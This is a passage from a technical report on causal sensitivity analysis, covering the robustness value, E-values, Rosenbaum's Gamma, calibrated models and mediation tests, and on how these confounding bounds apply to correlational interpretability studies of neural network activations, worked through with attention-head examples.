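A hidden variable that explains less than 28% of both leftovers can't remove the effect, but one that explains 20% of one and 50% of the other can remove it, so the robustness value doesn't replace the full formula. In the version for statistical significance, a hidden variable that explains about 23% of both leftovers is enough to make the result in this example insignificant at the 5% level.

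The third row of the table describes an extreme case, in which the hidden variable explains all the leftover variation in the outcome and so would need to explain only 10% of the leftover variation in the cause. This threshold always equals the partial R-squared of the cause with the outcome, which Kulnig Cinelli recommends reporting next to the robustness value.

The t-value alone is a poor measure of robustness to confounding, because it grows with the sample size. If the same t-value of 10 came from a regression with 90,000 degrees of freedom, the robustness value would be only 0.03. In interpretability studies, running a network on another 90,000 sentences takes little compute and can make a very fragile correlation look very strong.

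The formula is exact for one hidden variable and gives an upper limit for several. With several, the bias comes only from their sum weighted by their effects on the outcome, and that sum can't explain more of the cause than the whole set does. The set may include squares and products of variables, so the limit also covers nonlinear confounding.

### Comparing a hidden variable with a measured one

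A robustness value of 0.28 is reassuring only if no plausible hidden variable is that strong. Benchmarking helps judge this by calculating the bias from a hidden variable with the same strength as a chosen control, or some multiple of it.

Cinelli's example uses a survey of people from Darfur. Those whom attackers had physically injured scored 0.097 higher on an index of support for peace that runs from 0 to 1. The robustness value is 13.9% for the estimate and 7.6% for its statistical significance. The benchmark is gender, because attackers could see it and sexual violence was widespread. It is therefore reasonable to argue that within a village no hidden variable did more to determine who was injured. A hidden variable as strong as gender would explain at most 12% of the leftover variation in the index and 1% of the leftover variation in injury. Adjusting for it would leave 77% of the estimate.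 Adjusting for a variable twice as strong would leave 55%, and for one three times as strong, 32%, which might no longer be statistically significant.

An informal benchmark, which reads how strongly the control predicts the cause and the outcome straight from the regression output, can be badly wrong. Kulnig Cinelli shows this with a simulation where the cause has no effect and the hidden variable is exactly as strong as the measured control. The informal benchmark implies that such a variable could not explain away the estimate, when in fact it does. Omitting the hidden variable also biases the control's own coefficient. Both variables affect the cause, so they become correlated among cases with the same value of the cause, even if they were otherwise unrelated. Cinelli and Hazlett's formal benchmarks correct for this.

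The same dissertation criticises delta for mixing two comparisons. With one control and one unrelated hidden variable, delta is the ratio of their effects on the cause divided by the ratio of their effects on the outcome. A hidden variable that affects the cause as much as the control does, and the outcome twice as much, therefore has a delta of 0.5. Partial R-squared measures the two relationships separately, but it still relies on outside knowledge. In the Darfur example, that knowledge was about what attackers could see. A researcher who benchmarks one attention head against another would need a comparable reason to think that the strongest confounder is among the heads already in the regression.

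### Nonlinear models

A single regression coefficient poorly describes an effect that varies from case to case. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) extends the partial R-squared approach to average effects estimated with flexible machine-learning models.

The derivation relies on an average effect being equal to the average of the outcome multiplied by a weight. For a yes/no treatment, a treated case gets a weight of 1 divided by its probability of treatment, and an untreated case gets minus 1 divided by its probability of no treatment. In the headache survey, 20 of the 100 people with mild headaches took aspirin, so each of those 20 gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. Averaging weight times outcome over all 200 people gives the correct effect of −10 percentage points.

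A researcher who doesn't know about severity gets two things wrong for each person, the predicted outcome and the weight. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that the true effect minus the estimate equals the average product of these two errors. In the survey this average is −24 points, which is the gap between +14 and −10. They then factor the size of the bias:

|bias| = |ρ| × C_Y × C_D × S

S is a scaling factor that the data determine. The other three factors describe the hidden variable:

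- C_Y² is the share of the leftover variation in the outcome that the hidden variable explains. For headache severity it is 0.115.
- C_D² measures how much the hidden variable improves predictions of treatment, and its exact meaning depends on the target. For the average effect of a yes/no treatment, it is the proportional gain in average precision, where precision is 1 divided by the variance. Knowing severity raises the precision from 4 to 6.25, so C_D² is 0.56.
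- ρ is the correlation between the two errors. In the survey it is −1, so the bias is as large as the other factors allow.

A hidden variable can explain much of both the treatment and the outcome without causing bias, as long as the errors from omitting it are uncorrelated. Chernozhukov and colleagues give the example of a hidden variable U with a standard normal distribution, a treatment equal to U², and an outcome equal to the treatment's effect plus U. U completely determines the treatment and explains all of the outcome that the treatment doesn't, but omitting it causes no bias because U and U² are uncorrelated. Researchers rarely know ρ, the correlation between the errors, so they usually set it to 1 and accept a wider range.

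The paper's main application is to American 401(k) retirement plans. Workers whose employers offered a plan had $19,559 more in net financial assets than other workers. Adjusting for income, age and other characteristics reduced the gap to about $9,000 in a model with a constant effect and $8,000 in one without. Employers that offer plans may also pay matching contributions, which the data didn't record. Chernozhukov and colleagues assumed that this and other features of the employer could explain 4% of the leftover variation in assets and 3% of the leftover variation in eligibility. In the constant-effect model, the bias could then reach $4,196, but the lower confidence limit for the effect was still positive, at $2,497. The 4% is a worst case based on three years of the maximum employer match, 5% of income, and few applications will have such a concrete basis for their assumptions.

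The method drops the linear model but keeps other requirements. The measured and hidden variables together must account for all confounding, and one case's treatment must not affect another's outcome. The machine-learning models must become accurate quickly enough as the sample grows. The method also needs overlap, meaning that cases with the same measured and hidden characteristics must sometimes receive the treatment and sometimes not. Activations in a network often fail this requirement because the input determines them. Chernozhukov and colleagues require an average form of overlap, so that a few extreme weights can't dominate the result. For the average effect on those who were treated, *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) explains C_D² less technically, as the proportional rise in the average odds of treatment once the hidden variable is known.

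### The E-value

Epidemiologists usually compare risks by their ratio. In the headache survey, 42% of people who took aspirin and 28% of those who didn't still had a headache, so the risk ratio is 1.5. VanderWeele and Ding introduced the E-value in 2017 for estimates of this kind. It is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden confounder must have with both the cause and the outcome, beyond the measured controls, to explain away the association:

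E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For the survey this gives 1.5 + √0.75, or about 2.37. If the risk ratio is below 1, the researcher inverts it first.

The formula comes from an earlier bound by Ding and VanderWeele. If a confounder is *a* times as common among the treated, and multiplies the risk of the outcome by at most *b*, then it can inflate the risk ratio by a factor of at most

a × b / (a + b − 1)

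Setting *a* and *b* equal to E, and the whole expression equal to RR, gives a quadratic equation whose larger solution is the E-value. Severe headaches were four times as common among people who took aspirin, and severity multiplied the risk of a lasting headache by 3 in one group and 5 in the other. With *a* = 4 and *b* = 5, the factor is 20/8 = 2.5, more than enough to reduce a ratio of 1.5 to below 1. The true ratio, after adjusting for severity, is 0.75.

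The E-value is easy to compute, and a 2025 study has applied it to the behaviour of language models. But it depends only on RR, so two studies with the same risk ratio get the same E-value, however good or bad their controls are. All the evidence about whether such a confounder exists has to come from elsewhere. Kulnig Cinelli adds that the E-value is only an approximation for effects other than risk ratios, whereas the robustness value is exact for a linear regression. To use the E-value with a logit difference, an interpretability researcher would first have to convert the difference into a risk, for example by counting how often the model picks the wrong name.

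### Rosenbaum's Gamma

Rosenbaum's method limits only the relationship between the hidden variable and the treatment. Take two people with the same measured characteristics. Without hidden confounding, they have the same odds of treatment. Gamma (Γ) is the largest factor by which a hidden variable could make their odds differ:

1/Γ ≤ odds of treatment for one / odds of treatment for the other ≤ Γ

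If exactly one member of the pair received the treatment, each member's probability of being the treated one lies between 1/(1 + Γ) and Γ/(1 + Γ). This probability is one half when Γ is 1, as in a randomised trial, and between one third and two thirds when Γ is 2.

Suppose that in 16 of 20 matched pairs the treated person had the better result. If the treatment did nothing and Γ were 1, the probability of a result at least this good would be 0.006. If Γ were 1.5, a hidden variable could raise the treated person's chance of having the better result in each pair to as much as 0.6, and the probability of a result at least this good could rise to 0.051. The finding therefore stops being significant at the 5% level when a hidden variable can raise the odds of treatment by about half.

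This calculation assumes the worst in every pair. Chernozhukov and colleagues argue that such limits are stronger than necessary, because the bias in an average effect depends on averages. They discuss a closely related model in which a parameter Λ limits how far the hidden variable can move anyone's odds of treatment from what the measured variables predict. If the hidden variable is normally distributed, a few people will have extreme values, so no finite Λ may be large enough even when the variable hardly matters on average. For researchers who prefer to think in odds, they also derive that C_D² is at most (Λ − 1)²/Λ for the average effect of a yes/no treatment. If a hidden variable can at most double or halve the odds, C_D² is therefore at most 0.5.

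### Calibrated sensitivity models

Benchmarking usually comes last, after the researcher has found how strong a hidden variable must be. McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024), in *Calibrated sensitivity models*, instead build the comparison into the assumption:

hidden confounding ≤ k × measured confounding

McClean and colleagues call the multiple Γ, but this report calls it *k* because Rosenbaum's Γ is a different quantity. The researcher has to define both measured and hidden confounding, and McClean and colleagues work through three definitions. The simplest defines measured confounding as the largest change in the estimated effect from leaving out any one control. The second uses Rosenbaum's odds. If the most influential control can change the odds of treatment by a factor of 1.5, a *k* of 2 allows the hidden variable to change them by 1.5², or 2.25. The third compares the average outcomes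 of treated and untreated people under the same treatment.

McClean and colleagues applied the simplest version to 5,000 births in Pennsylvania. They estimated that a mother's smoking lowers birth weight by 272 grams. Leaving out the parents' education changed this estimate by 47 grams, more than leaving out any other control. If hidden confounding changes the estimate by at most *k* times that amount, the range for the effect is −272 ± 47*k* grams, which reaches zero when *k* is about 5.8.

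That figure was calculated as if the 47 grams were known exactly, but the 95% confidence interval around 47 runs from 0 to 118 grams. When McClean and colleagues included this uncertainty, the confidence interval for the effect reached zero at a *k* of about 3. For values of *k* below 2, however, including it made the result look stronger, because the end of the interval nearest zero moved further from zero.

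The result also depends on how the researcher defines measured confounding. A definition that makes it small raises the *k* needed to overturn a finding, and McClean and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could abuse this. The same thing can happen by accident when two controls carry nearly the same information, because leaving out either one changes little while the other remains. McClean and colleagues suggest leaving out groups of related variables to avoid this. The problem would be serious in a regression on attention heads, where several heads may respond to the same repeated name. Leaving them out one at a time would suggest that none of them matters.

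### Effects that pass through an intermediate variable

Mediation analysis asks how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. Interpretability researchers have the same question when they change the name in a sentence and want to know how much of the resulting change in the logit difference passes through a particular head. Let M(1) and M(0) be the values of the mediator with and without the treatment, and let Y(d, m) be the outcome when the treatment is *d* and the mediator is *m*. Then

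indirect effect = average of Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

direct effect = average of Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

The two add up to the total effect. Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome with the treatment and with the mediator at its untreated value. Nobody observes this outcome in an ordinary trial.

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010) estimate these effects by assuming sequential ignorability. This assumption requires the treatment to be as good as random given the measured characteristics, and the mediator to be as good as random given the treatment and those characteristics. Randomising the treatment guarantees only the first part. A researcher who picks the names at random still can't rule out that the sentence's wording affects both the head and the output. The characteristics must also precede the treatment. If an earlier head responds to the name, feeds into the head under study and affects the output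 by another route, controlling for it doesn't restore the assumption.

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto measure violations by a correlation, also called ρ but unrelated to the one above. One regression predicts the mediator from the treatment, and another predicts the outcome from the treatment and the mediator. Each leaves an error, and ρ is the correlation between the two errors. Sequential ignorability implies that ρ is 0. A hidden variable that raises both the mediator and the outcome makes it positive. The indirect effect is then

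b × (s_Y / s_M) × ( r − ρ × √((1 − r²) / (1 − ρ²)) )

where *b* is the treatment's effect on the mediator. The other quantities come from regressing the outcome and the mediator on the treatment alone: s_Y and s_M are the standard deviations of what is left over, and *r* is the correlation between the leftovers. With *b* at 0.5, both standard deviations at 1 and *r* at 0.4, the indirect effect is 0.20 if ρ is 0, about 0.11 if ρ is 0.2, and zero if ρ is 0.4. The effect always disappears when ρ equals *r*, so the critical value is easy to find. This version assumes linear equations without an interaction between treatment and mediator, and it doesn't cover confounders that the treatment itself affects, such as the earlier head.

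Kwon and Roth (2026), in *Testing Mechanisms*, avoid assumptions about what determines the mediator by asking an easier question, whether the treatment affects the outcome *only* through the proposed mechanism. Under this hypothesis, which they call the sharp null of full mediation, Y(d, m) depends on *m* alone. Their test requires a treatment that is as good as randomly assigned and, in the basic version, never lowers the mediator.

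They illustrate the test with a 2020 experiment in Saudi Arabia by Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott. Most men there underestimated how many other men approved of women working outside the home. The experimenters told a random group of men the true figures, then offered every man in the experiment a job-search service for his wife. The information led more men to sign up, and more of the wives applied for jobs over the following months. The service might explain the whole effect on applications, or the information might also have contributed by changing what happened at home.

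If the information affected job applications only through the service, it could not increase the number of women who applied for a job without being signed up. It would make no difference to families who would decline the service either way, and it would move some other families out of this group by getting them to sign up. But this group was larger among the informed families, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level, so the information must also have worked in some other way.

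The size of the violation gives a lower bound on how often this happened. Suppose half of the informed families declined the service, and 15% of all informed families both declined it and had a wife who applied for a job, compared with 10% of uninformed families. Every family that declined after getting the information would also have declined without it. The extra 5 percentage points must therefore come from this half, so the information changed the outcome for at least 0.05/0.5, or 10%, of them. In the real data, Kwon and Roth estimate a lower bound of 11%.

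The test can reject a mechanism as incomplete but can't confirm that it is complete. In Kwon and Roth's other example, therapy for new mothers improved their economic outcomes. The proposed mechanisms were a grandmother's presence in the home and a better relationship with the husband. The data ruled out each one alone as the full explanation but were consistent with the two together, though other mechanisms could also have contributed.

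Kwon and Roth also allow the assumption that the treatment never lowers the mediator to be weakened. The mediator can have several values or dimensions, but the number of possible values must be finite. A head's activity is continuous, so a researcher would have to sort it into bins. Changing the name could then alter the activity without moving it to another bin, and the test would count the effect of that change as bypassing the head. Network researchers have a more direct option, because they can set the head's activity themselves. Kwon and Roth mention experiments that randomise the mediator as an exception to the problem they address.

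### The methods compared

| Method | Target | Free parameter | Functional assumptions | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial R-squared and robustness value | A coefficient in a linear regression | Shares of the leftover variation in cause and outcome that hidden variables explain | Linear regression, though hidden variables may act nonlinearly | Coefficient, standard error and degrees of freedom; full data for benchmarks |
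| Extension to nonlinear models | An average effect | C_Y, C_D and the correlation between errors | No fixed shape for the outcome model; overlap | Full data, with enough cases for accurate machine-learning models |
| E-value | A risk ratio | The confounder's risk ratios with cause and outcome | No fixed shape; approximate for other kinds of effect | The estimated risk ratio |
| Rosenbaum's Gamma | A test for an effect in matched data | Largest factor by which a hidden variable changes the odds of treatment | No outcome model; the limit applies to every pair | Matched pairs with treatment and outcome |
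| Calibrated sensitivity model | The average effect of a yes/no treatment | Hidden confounding as a multiple of measured confounding | A chosen definition of confounding; overlap | Full data, with controls that change the estimate |
| Mediation correlation | The average indirect effect | Correlation between the errors in mediator and outcome | Linear equations; no confounder that the treatment affects | Treatment that is as good as random, mediator and outcome |
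| Bounds on bypassing effects | Share of cases with an unchanged mediator whose outcome the treatment changes | None in the basic version; otherwise, the share of cases whose mediator may fall | Mediator with finitely many values that the treatment never lowers | Treatment that is as good as random, mediator and outcome |

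## Correlations between activations and behaviour

These bounds suit the data that interpretability researchers get when they run a network on many inputs, record its activations and outputs, and look for a relationship between the two without intervening. Whether a bound is meaningful depends on what the researcher leaves out of the regression. It also depends on how the researcher handles the fact that the input completely determines the activation, which is the supposed cause. Economists rarely have to deal with this.

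### Inputs, components and models as cases

The possible confounders in a regression depend on what its cases are. Most often, each case is one input, and the omitted variable can be any property of the input that affects both the activation and the output. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small networks to read a series of tokens and then produce the same number of response tokens. In the basic version of this task, the omitted variable is position in the sequence. Position is tied to the number of tokens read so far, so an activation that tracks position will also correlate with the count and with when the network stops. They broke this link by inserting meaningless tokens at random, and found that some transformers could partly rely on position unless their training data included such tokens. They also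 tested their explanations by changing activations, and they argue against relying on correlations alone.

Other regressions treat each component of a single model as a case and test whether components with more of some property matter more. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos et al., 2018) measured how selectively units in image classifiers responded to one class of image. Selectivity poorly predicted how much removing a unit damaged performance. If the two had been correlated, the omitted variables would have been other properties of the units, such as their layer or the size of their outputs. For example, units in later layers might be more selective and also closer to the output. Components of one model also feed into each other, which violates the assumption that one case's treatment doesn't affect another case's outcome.

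The cases can also be whole models. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) asked ten language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters to compare things, such as which of two rivers is longer. Accuracy rose with size, although two mid-sized models were better than much bigger ones at stating the numbers being compared. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at choosing when to rely on the numbers they know. But models of different sizes may also differ in their training data and fine-tuning, and in this study the models with more than 10 billion parameters ran in 8-bit precision while the others ran in 16-bit. Ten models are too few to control for all these differences.

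Asking each model thousands of questions doesn't help, because a model's size is the same for all its answers. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) discusses the problem this creates for benchmarking, in which researchers judge a hidden variable by comparing it with a measured one. All ten models answered questions about the same pairs, so nothing about a pair can predict a model's size. A researcher who used the fame of the rivers as a benchmark would wrongly conclude that hidden variables are unrelated to size and therefore harmless, because the hidden variables that could confound the result are properties of the models.

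Comparisons between checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved during training, have a similar weakness. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) showed that attention heads that continue repeated patterns form during the same short period of training in which models become much better at using earlier text. Anything else the models learned in that period is a possible confounder, so the paper also reports ablations.

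### E-values for a model's shortcuts

Lehmann and colleagues also calculated E-values, which seems to be the closest anyone has come to applying a confounding bound to this kind of evidence. They suspected that the models were using shortcuts instead of comparing numbers. A model might choose the more popular river, the one the question mentions first, or the one whose name tends to appear near words like "longest".

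Their questions covered ten attributes, from the length of rivers to the height of buildings. Each pair appeared in six wordings and in both orders, which made 12 prompts per pair. For each prompt, Lehmann and colleagues recorded four yes/no features:

- popularity: whether the larger item is also the more popular one
- order: whether the larger item comes first
- co-occurrence: whether the larger item's name is more closely associated with words for large values
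- internal knowledge: whether the numbers that the model gives when asked directly put the pair in the right order

These features overlap in natural data. For example, Mount Everest is famous because it is so tall. Lehmann and colleagues therefore selected prompts so that all 16 combinations of the four features were equally common. For each feature, they divided the model's accuracy on prompts with the feature by its accuracy on prompts without it, then converted this risk ratio to an E-value.

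| Feature | Risk ratio | E-value |
|---|---|---|
| Order | almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B, one of the smallest models | 3.28 for the same model |
| Popularity | about 1.1 to 1.25 | about 1.1 to 1.6 |
| Co-occurrence | about 1.05 to 1.15 | about 1.1 to 1.6 |
| Internal knowledge | about 1.5 for the largest models | above 2 |

The figures for popularity don't quite agree, since a risk ratio of 1.25 gives an E-value of 1.81.

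The largest E-value matters least, because the design of the experiment already justifies the causal claim about order. The researchers ran every pair in both orders, so order can't be related to anything about the pair. No hidden property of the rivers could explain why Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right with one order as with the other, and the finding would be just as secure with an E-value of 1.3.

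Nobody assigned popularity or co-occurrence, so an E-value is at least relevant to them. One possible confounder is the gap between the two values. When one city is fifty times the size of another, the larger city is more likely to be the popular one, and the model is more likely to answer correctly. If such easy pairs are 1.5 times as common when popularity points to the right answer, and the model is 1.5 times as likely to be right about them, they could inflate the risk ratio by a factor of up to 1.5 × 1.5 / 2 = 1.125, enough to account for the smaller popularity effects. Lehmann and colleagues accept that unmeasured variables could more easily explain the effects of these two cues.

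They are more confident about internal knowledge, and describe an E-value above 2 as comparatively strong causal robustness. That confidence seems hard to justify. A model trained on a lot of text about two rivers is more likely to give the right lengths for them, and also more likely to pick the longer one, whether or not it uses the lengths to choose. The extra text could plausibly double both probabilities.

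E-values also depend on the model's accuracy without the cue. If a cue raises accuracy from 50% to 60%, the risk ratio is 1.2 and the E-value is 1.69. If it raises accuracy from 80% to 90%, the risk ratio is 1.125 and the E-value is 1.5. Lehmann and colleagues warn against comparing risk ratios between models for this reason, and the warning also applies to E-values.

All these features are properties of the prompt or the model's answers. Lehmann and colleagues didn't examine activations, so their E-values provide no evidence about which components produce the shortcuts.

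### Why recording a neuron doesn't show its role

Neuroscientists met the corresponding problem with activations first. Jones and Kording (2019), in *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question*, argue that when neuroscientists say that a neuron represents or encodes a stimulus, they usually mean that it helps to turn the stimulus into behaviour. This is a claim about mediation, and it would be easy to test if the recorded neurons were the only route from stimulus to behaviour. With *s* for the stimulus, *r* for the recorded activity and *b* for the behaviour, the effect of the activity on the behaviour would be

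cov(s, b) / cov(s, r)

This estimate is how much the behaviour changes with the stimulus, divided by how much the activity changes with it. But experimenters usually record only a tiny proportion of an animal's neurons. Jones and Kording warn that the estimate can be arbitrarily wrong if the stimulus also affects the behaviour through the unrecorded neurons.

The two attention heads from the earlier example show how wrong. Heads A and B both respond to the input, but only B affects the output. This time, let their activity vary continuously, with invented numbers:

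- S is a property of the sentence, such as how clearly it repeats a name, and has a variance of 1.
- A is S plus noise with a variance of 0.25.
- B is S plus separate noise with a variance of 0.25.
- Y, the logit difference, equals B.

The noise stands for other properties of the sentence, since a network has no randomness of its own. Here cov(S, Y) and cov(S, A) are both 1, so the formula gives head A an effect of 1, although its true effect is 0. The formula also gives head B an effect of 1, which is correct.

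Jones and Kording list four kinds of evidence that together make mediation more believable. The neurons' activity should correlate with the stimulus and the behaviour, inactivating the neurons should stop the behaviour, activating them should produce it, and parallel pathways should not carry the same activity. They say that such experiments are rare and generally not feasible in mammals. The same experiments take little compute in an artificial neural network.

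### A coefficient-stability bound on a head with no effect

Suppose a researcher has only recordings of head A and the output Y. Regressing Y on A gives a slope of cov(A, Y) / var(A) = 1/1.25 = 0.80 and an R-squared of 0.64. These values look like strong evidence that head A affects the output, even though it has no effect.

The researcher then adds a control, C, which is the activity of another head that responds weakly to the repeated name. C equals S plus noise with a variance of 1, and it has no effect on Y either. The coefficient on A becomes

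(var(C) × cov(A, Y) − cov(A, C) × cov(C, Y)) / (var(A) × var(C) − cov(A, C)²) = (2 − 1) / (2.5 − 1) ≈ 0.67

and R-squared rises to 0.667. With delta and R-max both at 1, Oster's approximation gives

0.667 − 0.133 × (1 − 0.667) / (0.667 − 0.640) = 0.667 − 1.667 = −1.0

As delta goes from 0 to 1, the adjusted coefficient goes from 0.67 to −1.0. This range contains the true effect of zero, so the bound holds. But it also contains effects of both signs, some larger in magnitude than the original estimate, so a researcher could not use it to determine whether A raises or lowers Mary's logit. The range is wide because the control added only 0.027 to R-squared and left 12.5 times as much unexplained, and the formula multiplies the small change in the coefficient by that ratio.

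A less noisy control improves the estimate, but it doesn't settle the sign:

| Noise variance in the control | Coefficient on A | R-squared | Range with R-max at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.648 | −1.0 to 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.667 | −1.0 to 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.747 | −1.0 to 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.800 | −1.0 to 0.00 |

Running the network on more sentences wouldn't change any of these numbers. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulations with networks that estimate the effect of an image. Noisier controls left more bias, and a larger sample did not remove it.

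In the last row, the control is S itself and the coefficient is correct, but the range still extends to −1.0. The remaining 20% of the variation in Y comes from B's own noise, which is unrelated to A, but with delta at 1 the formula treats that noise as if it were related to A in the same way as the control. Setting R-max to 0.8 would make the adjusted coefficient exactly 0 for every noisy control in the table, and the perfect control would need no adjustment, but a researcher could not tell from the data that 0.8 is the right value.

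The range covers the truth in this example because delta happens to lie between 0 and 1. The control C and the hidden variable B are related, since both depend on S, so we have to calculate delta with Oster's redefinition, which splits B into the part that C predicts and the part that it doesn't. This gives a delta of 0.67 when R-max is 1. Taken at face value, that means the hidden variable is less important than the measured one, although B determines Y completely and C has no effect on Y.

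Diegert and colleagues found the same kind of distortion in real data. They treated 22 variables from the frontier study as the complete list of relevant ones, hid some of them, and calculated delta. When they kept only three, delta was below 1 for about 71% of the possible choices, which wrongly suggests that those three mattered more than the 19 hidden ones. A delta limit of 1 is therefore hard to justify for attention heads, many of which respond to the same properties of a sentence. The range could also miss the true value if a hidden head was active on the same sentences as A but pushed against the correct name, because delta could then be negative.

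A robustness value would be even more misleading. It is 58% in the regression with C, yet S explains 67% of the leftover variation in A and 40% of that in Y, which is just enough to remove the whole estimate. Most economists would find a value of 58% very reassuring, and few social scientists expect a missing variable to be as strong as S. Such variables are quite ordinary in a network, because many components compute similar functions of the same input.

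### What determinism changes

A deterministic network has an R-max of exactly 1 for an outcome such as the logit difference. Randomness returns if the outcome is a word sampled from the model's probabilities, which Lehmann and colleagues avoided by always taking the most probable token. Although R-max is known in the deterministic case, it is at its highest possible value and so gives the widest range.

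Determinism can also make a bound too narrow. Suppose A were an exact copy of B that no later component uses. Regressing Y on A would give a coefficient of 1 and an R-squared of 1. No hidden variable could increase that R-squared, so the formula would bound the bias at zero and the robustness value would be 100%, even though ablating A would have no effect on Y. The methods rule out this case by assuming that the cause isn't an exact function of the other variables, but that assumption can easily fail in a network with redundant components.

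The more general difficulty is lack of overlap. If a researcher controls for every activation upstream of A to avoid confounding, A can't vary, because those activations determine it. The omitted variable formula then divides by zero, because its denominator is the variance left in A after controlling for them. A linear regression may still leave some of A unexplained, but only because heads are nonlinear functions of the residual stream and a linear model fits them poorly.

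If a researcher controls for only some upstream activations, the omitted ones are hidden variables that, together with the controls, explain all of the leftover variation in A. In the partial R-squared method, this makes R²_X equal to 1. The bias formula divides by 1 − R²_X, so the bound is infinite unless the hidden variables have no relationship with the outcome. Rosenbaum's Gamma has no finite limit either, because the odds that a head is active given the full input are zero or infinite. To get a finite bound, the researcher has to argue that only some of the hidden variables affect the output by a route that bypasses A.

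*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) describes the same dilemma in estimating the effect of how strongly a text expresses a concept. Texts that differ in how strongly they express it usually differ in other ways too. One could control for these differences with an embedding, a vector that summarises the whole text, but the embedding also captures the concept. Given the embedding, the probability that a text is in the high-concept group is either 0 or 1, so the data no longer determine the effect.

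Estimates can become unreliable even before the controls fully explain the treatment. *Ill-Conditioned Orthogonal Scores in Double Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a method that uses machine-learning models to adjust for controls, and reports its condition number, which measures how much the calculation magnifies small errors. With linear regression or a closely related method, the condition number was about 2.2 when the controls explained 90% of the treatment and nearly 8 when they explained 97%. In the 97% case, it was about the same at both sample sizes. According to *Local Sensitivity Under Transport Restrictions* (2026), a hidden confounder also does the most damage where overlap is thin, and one that mainly affects cases with good overlap is almost harmless, even if it is large on average. If a head is active on nearly all sentences that repeat a name and on almost no others, the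 few exceptions would largely determine the estimate, so a hidden property of those exceptions would be particularly damaging.

In the two-head example, overlap holds because the researcher needs to control only for S, and A still varies with its own noise, which is unrelated to Y. A real head's remaining variation also comes from properties of the sentence, and these can affect the output through the residual stream without passing through the head. The researcher can't tell from recordings which properties do this.

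### Controls that make the answer worse

Researchers can't control for every component, so they have to choose which ones to include. In the two-head example, the ideal control is head B. Adding it to the regression brings the coefficient on head A to 0 and R-squared to 1. But a model has many other components, and some of them make bad controls.

Components downstream of A are the easiest to recognise, because the order of the layers is known. Controlling for a later head that reads A's output removes the part of A's effect that passes through that head. Bridgeford, Caffo and colleagues (2025), in *How causal perspectives can inform problems in computational neuroscience*, illustrate the same problem using brain scans from several sites. A person's age may affect the measurements directly, and also indirectly by influencing which site scans them, so controlling for the site leaves only the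 direct effect.

A coefficient-stability bound treats this loss as confounding and extrapolates from it. Suppose an early head raises the logit difference by 2 for each unit of activity, 0.5 directly and 1.5 through a later head, with no confounding. The early head's activity has a variance of 1, and the later head's activity and the logit difference each have independent noise with a variance of 1. Without controls, the regression correctly estimates the total effect as 2, with an R-squared of 0.55. Controlling for the later head lowers the coefficient to 0.5 and raises R-squared to 0.86. With delta and R-max both set to 1, the adjusted coefficient is −0.17. The range from −0.17 to 0.5 excludes the true total effect but includes zero, so a researcher might well conclude that the head has no effect.

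Controlling for an upstream component can also make confounding worse. *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates* (Pearl, 2012) shows that controlling for a variable that influences the cause more than the outcome tends to increase the bias from any confounder left uncontrolled. The control removes variation in the cause that is unrelated to the confounder, so the confounder accounts for more of the variation that remains.

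In the two-head example, A's noise is a variable of this kind. Suppose it is sentence length, which affects A but not Y. Controlling for it leaves only the part of A that comes from S, and the coefficient on A rises from 0.80 to 1.00, further from the true effect of zero. R-squared also rises, from 0.64 to 0.80, so the new regression looks better. With delta and R-max at 1, Oster's approximation gives 1.25, so the range runs from 1.00 to 1.25, which excludes zero. The control violates one of Oster's conditions because sentence length alone explains none of Y, but a researcher who looked only at the rise in R-squared would miss this.

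Adjusting for a genuine confounder can increase bias. *The Mechanics of Omitted Variable Bias* (Steiner and Kim, 2016) shows that in a regression with one measured and one unmeasured confounder, adjusting for the measured one doesn't necessarily reduce the bias. In an example from *Causal Simulation Experiments* (2020), adding a control that blocks a confounding path increases the bias by about 65%. The risk is greatest for controls that predict the cause well and the outcome poorly. Earlier activations that feed directly into a head often fit this description, and a careful researcher would probably try them first as controls.

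Dalal, Horng and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding*, derive the size of the bias when the control is an imperfect measurement of the hidden variable, as C is of S. If the control equals the hidden variable plus noise, the bias in the coefficient is

γ × var(noise) × b / var(Ã)

Here γ is the hidden variable's effect on the outcome, *b* is the slope from regressing the cause on the control, and Ã is the part of the cause that the control doesn't predict. In the two-head example, γ and the noise variance are both 1, *b* is 0.5 and var(Ã) is 0.75. The bias is therefore 0.5/0.75 = 0.67, which is the entire coefficient.

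The last two quantities in the formula come from measured data, so a researcher can calculate b / var(Ã) and use it as a warning sign. Standard sensitivity analysis may not give this warning. Dalal and colleagues simulated two studies with the same hidden variable, the same effect of that variable on the outcome and equally noisy controls. In one study, the hidden variable almost completely determined the cause.

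| | Cause closely tied to the control | Cause loosely tied to the control |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 2.40 | 3.00 |
| Estimated effect | 3.48 | 3.32 |
| Bias | 1.08 | 0.32 |
| Robustness value | 0.833 | 0.838 |

The bias is more than three times as large in one study as in the other, but their robustness values are almost identical.

Dalal and colleagues also applied the ratio to American health surveys. They concluded that estimates of smoking's effect on lung cancer are more sensitive to hidden confounding in recent data because smoking has become more closely tied to poverty. The direction of the change is plausible, but its size is suspicious. Among men, the coefficient on the poverty index was about 640 times as large in 2015–16 as in 1971–74, while a standard measure of how well all the controls together predict smoking rose only from 0.61 to about 0.70. The ratio depends on the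 control's units, so much of the jump could be due to the two surveys scaling the index differently.

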